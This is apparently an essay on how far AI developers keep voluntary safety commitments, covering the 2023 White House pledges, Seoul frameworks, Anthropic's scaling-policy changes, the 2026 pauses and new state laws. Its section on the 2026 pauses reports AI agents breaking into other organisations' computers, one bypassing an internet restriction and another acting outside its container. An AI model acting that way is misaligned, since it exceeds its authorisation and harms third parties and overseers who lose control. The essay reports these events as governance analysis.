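AI companies only began making joint safety promises to governments in 2023, so there isn't yet enough data for the kind of statistical studies done on constitutions. Researchers have instead checked the promises one at a time. The same three levels of implementation apply. Suppose a company promises to protect its model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The company invokes the promise by citing it in a policy document and enacts it by limiting which employees can access the weights. The intended outcome is that nobody steals them. Almost all the available evidence concerns enactment.

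### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights
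- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The White House set up no system for checking whether they did any of this.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

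The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent.

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies are especially likely to stay silent about model-weight security, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. The commitment on model-weight security had the lowest average score, and eleven companies scored zero on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of its three indicators.

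Wang and colleagues give the average for weight security as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure must be right. If eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two indicators, the average cannot be higher than 21 per cent.

The low scores on rewarding people who report flaws are harder to explain by companies' failure to disclose what they do, because a company that offers such rewards wants outsiders to know about them. The average score was 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also describe a 2024 MIT Technology Review article whose reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied. She found evidence of progress on testing and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and rewarding reports of flaws.

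Other scores were too generous. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but any company with a product to sell would do that anyway.

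The July 2023 commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models lagged behind could comply without changing anything. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than a company's own best model.

The scores fit the view that companies promise what they are already committed to doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on carrying out safety commitments, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. The advice may have helped, but the Forum's six members include the largest developers,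 which have the most staff for this work.

The researchers would have needed scores from before July 2023 to see what the promises changed. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether it changed what the companies did.

### From the Seoul summit to published frameworks

Companies made a more specific promise in May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories, this time including Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati companies. Each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. The law firm Freshfields reports in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each also agreed not to develop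 or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Ten of the sixteen signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one when they signed. Most of the other seven published theirs in February 2025, as the French summit approached, which suggests the deadline influenced them. The table compares the list of signatories with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

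| By December 2025 | Number of the 16 signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10 |
| Gave conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Set capability thresholds | 8 |
| Gave conditions for halting development | 6 |

The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. They are also in every other row, so just over a third of the signatories had put all the main parts of the Seoul promise into a framework nearly a year after the deadline.

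METR's survey includes no framework from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers two of these six developers. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, it reports that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, and it urges Mistral to publish one.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and found a median of 18 per cent. Companies never agreed to meet those industries' standards, so the score doesn't measure how much of the Seoul promise they kept. A fairer comparison is with the 54 per cent that a company would have scored by copying the best existing framework on each criterion, which is three times the median.

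The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic received a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the panel chose its own weights, so the grades deserve some caution. The reasons for them are more informative. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. Outsiders cannot tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision whether to release a model. These companies have published frameworks without giving anyone a clear duty to act on them.

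### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. To keep this commitment, Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying models whenever they became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

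Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It introduced these and other stricter protections in May 2025. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its policy as a success, but a safeguard built to meet a written requirement is better evidence of the policy's effect than a general statement of support.

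Anthropic also changed its rules, and it lists the changes on its policy updates page. After the first year, it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it introduced the stricter protections, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Neither change was large, but they show that a company that is free to rewrite its rules can easily avoid breaking them.

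Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains narrower commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also aims to follow its own safety recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. An April 2026 update clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, but did not commit it to doing so.

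Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had done less than it hoped. Some of the security it might eventually need was also beyond any single company; the research organisation RAND had described the highest standard as "currently not possible".

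The argument about competition is plausible, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. It also writes that the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while less careful developers went ahead, "has not yet arisen". The pledge was therefore never tested, and nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept it. The problems with the biology tests are a good reason to write better thresholds, but a weaker reason to give up the promise attached to them.

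The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, was more sympathetic. It noted that the company had not lowered any of its existing protections, and concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments on paper that the company would not follow. These judgements are compatible, because openly withdrawing a promise is better than secretly ignoring it, but someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge has still lost something.

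The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. In December 2025, six signatories had frameworks that gave conditions for halting development. Four of those six are on the institute's list of companies that have retreated from their pledges.

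### What Anthropic's new goals have produced

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates, and regular Risk Reports. In the policy, it describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its own progress openly. It also says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them.

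Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former roadmap items, covers the first eight months.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Start experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as done by 8 July |
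| Check that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Find ways round its own weapons filters better than outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

(Claude is Anthropic's AI model, and its constitution is a document that describes how the company wants it to behave.)

The last goal is the most impressive, because Anthropic had set a test it could fail. It compared an automated system with the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks or months. However, Anthropic did the measuring itself, and as of October it had not published a detailed account.

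Anthropic was more lenient with other goals. Ten days before the original 15 May deadline for one of the two security projects, it moved the deadline to 30 September, saying it needed the staff for another safety goal. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan. For the retired goal on Claude's constitution, it admitted that it had challenged its own arguments about the model's safety less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely reviewing samples of its training data, because the reviews found nothing that its existing checks had missed.

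These may all have been sensible decisions, but Anthropic chooses the goals, keeps some details secret and judges its own progress. Most of the goals call for a report, a prototype or a procedure. A company could meet them all without outsiders knowing whether its models had become safer.

Outsiders learn more from the Risk Reports, the first of which Anthropic published in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on automated research, then wrote a second review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report both covers a model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. The company largely decides whether a report meets these conditions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but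 Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

That second report disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. It also reports that Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low".

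Anthropic presents these filters as its old policy's main achievement, so the lapse shows how far a written procedure can be from one that works everywhere. The lapse is also the best evidence for the new system, because Anthropic had promised to report departures from the protections it described, and outsiders might never have heard about this one without that promise.

Politicians have had less success getting information from Anthropic. In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that his answers about cybersecurity incidents disclosed in July were "insufficient". Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested or said how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment meant to confine it.

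### The pauses of 2026

Several developers stopped work on their best models in the summer and autumn of 2026, a much greater sacrifice for a company than publishing a framework.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with "Critical" capabilities even during development. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). This is the clearest case of a developer acting on its written framework, because the framework set the threshold and required the precautions. OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September but still began a limited release two days later.

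Other pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). After Anthropic found that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

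On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

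A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made a more expensive decision, dropping its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions required sacrifices, so they are stronger signals than a published framework, but they do not prove that the written commitments worked. A model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so a developer with no framework might have stopped too. Apart from the pause on 7 August, the companies mostly explained their decisions by citing a particular incident or test result.

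The companies also did more than they had recently been willing to promise. The Future of Life Institute's July report notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed slowing or pausing AI development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time and under terms others could check. Neither would commit to going first. Within weeks, both had stopped some of their work without waiting for other companies. These pauses were short and partial, though, and dealt with faults in their own systems, whereas the industry-wide pause they had discussed was a response to the speed of AI development as a whole.

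### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators regardless of what others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

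Anthropic says in its roadmap that these embedded evaluators will have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. On 19 October it added the goal of publishing, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments could support such access, covering who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how to protect their independence. These details matter more than the pledge itself, because an evaluator whom the company pays, can dismiss and can stop from publishing would have little power over it.

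Anthropic also set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to, so it will miss this goal only if it does neither by then.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He also said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

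An auditor and an overseer would both be improvements on the 2023 commitments, which had neither. All the accord's signatories except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments, and Wang and colleagues found public evidence that each of these companies had met between half and five-sixths of the indicators. Researchers can assess compliance with the accord in the same way only if the companies disclose who audits them and what the auditors find.

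## How far the constitutional record applies to AI developers

The case for expecting AI commitments to fare like directive principles is a short argument:

1. Constitutional goals that no court could enforce mostly advanced only when something else pushed them, such as a governing party that wanted them anyway, an organised movement or a later law.
2. The voluntary commitments of AI developers are unenforceable in the same way.
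3. So most of these commitments will also need a push.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison before, so critics have not tested it. The closest published argument is in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article about the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. It treats the constitution as serious philosophy but argues that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient", which it blames on institutional design rather than bad faith. Jeffrey Usman made much the same complaint about directive principles, which he called a design defect.

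The Irish and Indian records support the first premise. The second is weaker because company commitments differ from directive principles in ways that affect how likely companies are to keep them, and some of these commitments now have legal force.

### Who can change the text, and who can object

Ireland needs a referendum to delete a directive principle. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that "the central principle is trust", because the company can change the contents at any time.

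Voluntary safety commitments are weaker than directive principles because a company can withdraw a goal before anyone can use it against the company. India's judges could hold a missed deadline against the state 33 years later because the deadline was still in the constitution. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy and keeps an archive of old goals, so outsiders can at least see when it backs away from one.

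Easy amendment also has advantages, because a developer can correct its commitments faster than a country can amend its constitution. In April 2026 Anthropic rewrote a definition because readers had noticed that it could mean two things, and later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

The people who can punish a broken promise also differ. Voters judge a government's whole record every few years, while an engineer at an AI company can resign at any time over a single broken commitment. Anthropic's staff also probably know more about its commitments than most Irish voters knew about Article 45, because the company promises to show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. It also promises to let staff report suspected breaches anonymously and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

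Amodei says that recruits can put pressure on rivals too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him describing how he asked new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates will name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The method is also limited to practices that applicants know about.

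Investors could strengthen or weaken a company's safety commitments. Anthropic has filed the document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public. A misleading statement in such a filing can lead to lawsuits, so any safety promise the company repeats there would gain some legal weight. But new shareholders may want faster releases, and employees who own shares have some of the same interest. The people most at risk from a catastrophe are generally neither staff nor shareholders, and they cannot vote the company's managers out. AI developers probably face quicker pressure than governments do, but from a much narrower group of people.

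### Rivals and time

Competition makes voluntary safety commitments harder to keep than most directive principles. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, whereas India did not risk losing its place to another country by spending money on schools. The possible loss of customers raises b, the term in the critics' inequality for the gain from neglecting a goal.

Anthropic has shown that an AI developer can accept a substantial delay despite competition. In November 2026 the company announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He considered six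 weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Like the pauses of the summer, this decision is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than of the power of written goals. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, and Amodei presented the delay as a decision to meet a higher standard, not as something an existing rule required. The company also had its own reasons to improve security, since a thief who copied its model could sell the same product. The delay fits the view that a committed organisation will act with or without a written goal.

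A more serious difference is that AI developers may have much less time. India took a median of about fifty years to pass the main law for each of the eight goals examined earlier. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that is even roughly right, pressure that takes decades to build will come too late. There might also be no second attempt after a catastrophic AI accident, whereas India could still educate the next group of children after failing the last one.

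Yet legislators have moved much faster on AI than on any of those goals. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and a California law requiring large developers to have one took effect in January 2026, less than two and a half years later. The quickest of the eight Indian goals took six years. Wang and colleagues note that the White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Directive principles had no planned replacement. The AI commitments may therefore succeed by preparing the way for a law, even if companies keep them imperfectly in the meantime.

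### Goals that a company sets for itself

Company managers set goals for themselves and know what staff and budget they have, whereas the drafters of a constitution set goals for future governments, which may have different priorities and no money. Companies should therefore meet more of their goals than governments do, but an observer learns less from their success because managers can choose goals they expect to reach anyway.

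Anthropic's roadmap gives an unusual chance to check this because the company stated in advance how confident it was. It was "highly confident" that it would finish an internal report on data retention and start its experimental security projects, and it did both early or within about a day of the target date. It was moderately confident that it could find ways around its weapons filters better than outsiders could, and it did so almost three months early. It was also moderately confident about most of its goal on Claude's constitution, but later retired that goal after completing only part of it. Four goals are too few to show a pattern, but Anthropic's success with the weapons filters is better evidence of effort than its success with the two goals it was highly confident of meeting.

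The company says these public goals are mainly a "forcing function" that makes busy departments cooperate on work none of them would put first. An unenforceable goal could plausibly matter in this way without any outsider punishing anyone. But when Anthropic decided against a further goal on data retention, it said other internal processes would provide enough pressure. For that project, at least, it did not think a public deadline would add much.

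AI developers also tend to set goals that are precise about procedures and vague about results. Anthropic can state the day by which it will publish a report, but it says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. India had the opposite problem with schooling, since anyone could count the children outside school but the constitution did not say how to get them in. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment include both a goal and the evidence that would count as meeting it. Even a company that followed this advice might prove only that it had completed its procedures, because a catastrophe that has not happened is hard to measure.

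### The chemical industry's pledge

Chemical companies are a closer comparison to AI developers than states are, because they also made joint promises while competing with one another. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and badly damaged the industry's reputation. By the end of the decade, the main American trade association had adopted Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. Members had to pledge to follow it, but in its first decade they faced no outside audits and no real penalty for falling short.

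King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the pledge reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals each year. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996, covering years before and after the programme began. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. They then compared the rate of improvement at companies that had joined with the rate at those that had not.

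Members polluted more to begin with than non-members of similar size and industry. The programme did not speed up their progress, and if anything they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that industries find it hard to regulate themselves without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that King and Lenox could not measure. The plants also reported their own emissions. But dirtier plants usually have more cheap improvements available, which should have favoured the members in the comparison. The result is hard to explain if the pledge greatly reduced pollution.

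Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, however, estimated that joining Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at a plant by more than two-thirds. The contrast with pollution makes sense if companies honour the parts of a pledge that protect their own interests. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and may kill its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

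If AI developers behave similarly, they will probably do more to stop thieves from stealing their models than to prevent harms that fall mainly on other people. Their low scores for model security under the White House commitments don't show whether this is true, because the scores measured only what companies had published. AI researchers also lack anything like the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises only because a law required plants to report what they released, whether or not they had joined the industry's voluntary program.

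### The laws that now stand behind the frameworks

Several governments have begun to require disclosure from AI developers, and some also penalize developers for breaking their promises. The laws differ in how much of a commitment they enforce.

| Law | Timing | What it mainly enforces |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force from January 2026 | The published promise, along with disclosure |
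| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Disclosure and the truth of public statements |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | The published promise, through outside checks |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The goal of limiting severe risks |

California's AI safety law applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that breaks its own published commitments also breaks the law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting problems, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the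 first AI safety act*. A million dollars is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company these duties cover, so managers may worry more about bad publicity and the discovery of internal documents than about the fine.

California lets each developer set the standard in its own framework. The developer can later lower that standard if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Legal backing therefore gives a company more reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less.

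Anthropic says it handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents so that its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy can concentrate on the company's most important measures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally, a criticism Zvi Mowshowitz repeats in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Irish civil servants made a similar separation in the 1930s when they moved social goals out of the articles that courts could enforce. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since one document cannot easily serve both purposes, but readers who assume that California enforces everything in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy are probably mistaken.

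The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York legislators cut the act's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, but private citizens cannot sue. The state could therefore sue a company for claiming to follow its framework while ignoring it. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules, which might eventually give New York more control over the substance of these frameworks.

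The audits in Illinois address a weakness of both laws. A state official who reads a company's published documents cannot easily tell whether its engineers followed them, while an auditor can look at internal records. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework cannot correct a framework whose requirements are too weak.

The European Union comes closest to enforcing the goal itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever they have promised. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to set measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Signatories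 also agree not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. The companies still choose the tiers, but a European regulator can challenge their choice, unlike an American regulator acting only on a published promise.

The American laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a light national standard, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, later leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin criticised this, and Mowshowitz thought the bill might be no better than passing nothing. Amodei has since said he opposes broad federal override. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risk of losing control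 of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He proposed mandatory testing and a regulator that could block the release, internal use or even training of a model whose risks were unacceptable.

Such a law would enforce the goal much more directly than anything now in force in the United States. Anthropic says in its policy that outside governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic, which published the first voluntary framework, therefore accepts much of the argument's conclusion, at least for commitments that one developer cannot safely keep alone.

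### One goal run through the Indian factors

In October 2026 Anthropic's roadmap still included a goal called "eyes on everything", with a target date of 1 January 2027. The company wants complete, central records of all its critical AI development work. It plans to have AI systems search those records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI models.

The Responsible Scaling Policy says Anthropic "will" gather and maintain the logs, while the roadmap says it "aims" to establish them and describes the goal as "moving toward" full coverage. This difference in wording probably matters less than it seems, because in India the firmness of the verb explained very little about which goals advanced.

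The goal's imprecision could be a bigger problem, because Anthropic decides which activities are critical and outsiders do not know how many there are. If its logs covered four-fifths of them on the target date, the company could report either substantial success or a missed goal. A gap in a private company's records is also visible only to insiders or to an evaluator with access, whereas anyone could see that India had not adopted a uniform civil code.

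Monitoring mostly requires staff time, computing power and some loss of freedom for researchers, who may find that it slows their work. The company also does not want to annoy these researchers because they are valuable employees. State politicians in India delayed strengthening village councils partly because they would lose power to the councils, and technical staff might resist close monitoring for a similar reason. So far there is no public sign of organised opposition.

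Anthropic's managers have strong reasons to want the records anyway, because a stolen or sabotaged model would hurt the company as well as the public. In India, goals advanced most reliably when those in power wanted them and no strong group opposed them, and this goal appears to meet both conditions. If that pattern holds, Anthropic will report the goal as fully or broadly achieved close to the target date. Coverage will be best where the logs protect the company's own property and worst where they would slow its researchers most.

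A delay of many months, despite continued support from managers, would count against that prediction. Meeting the date would not show that the company built the system because it had published the goal, since a company worried about theft might have built the same system without announcing it. Better evidence would be a record of managers moving engineers from a commercial project to this one because the public deadline was approaching. An embedded evaluator could look for such a record and also find out how much of the company's work is missing from the logs.
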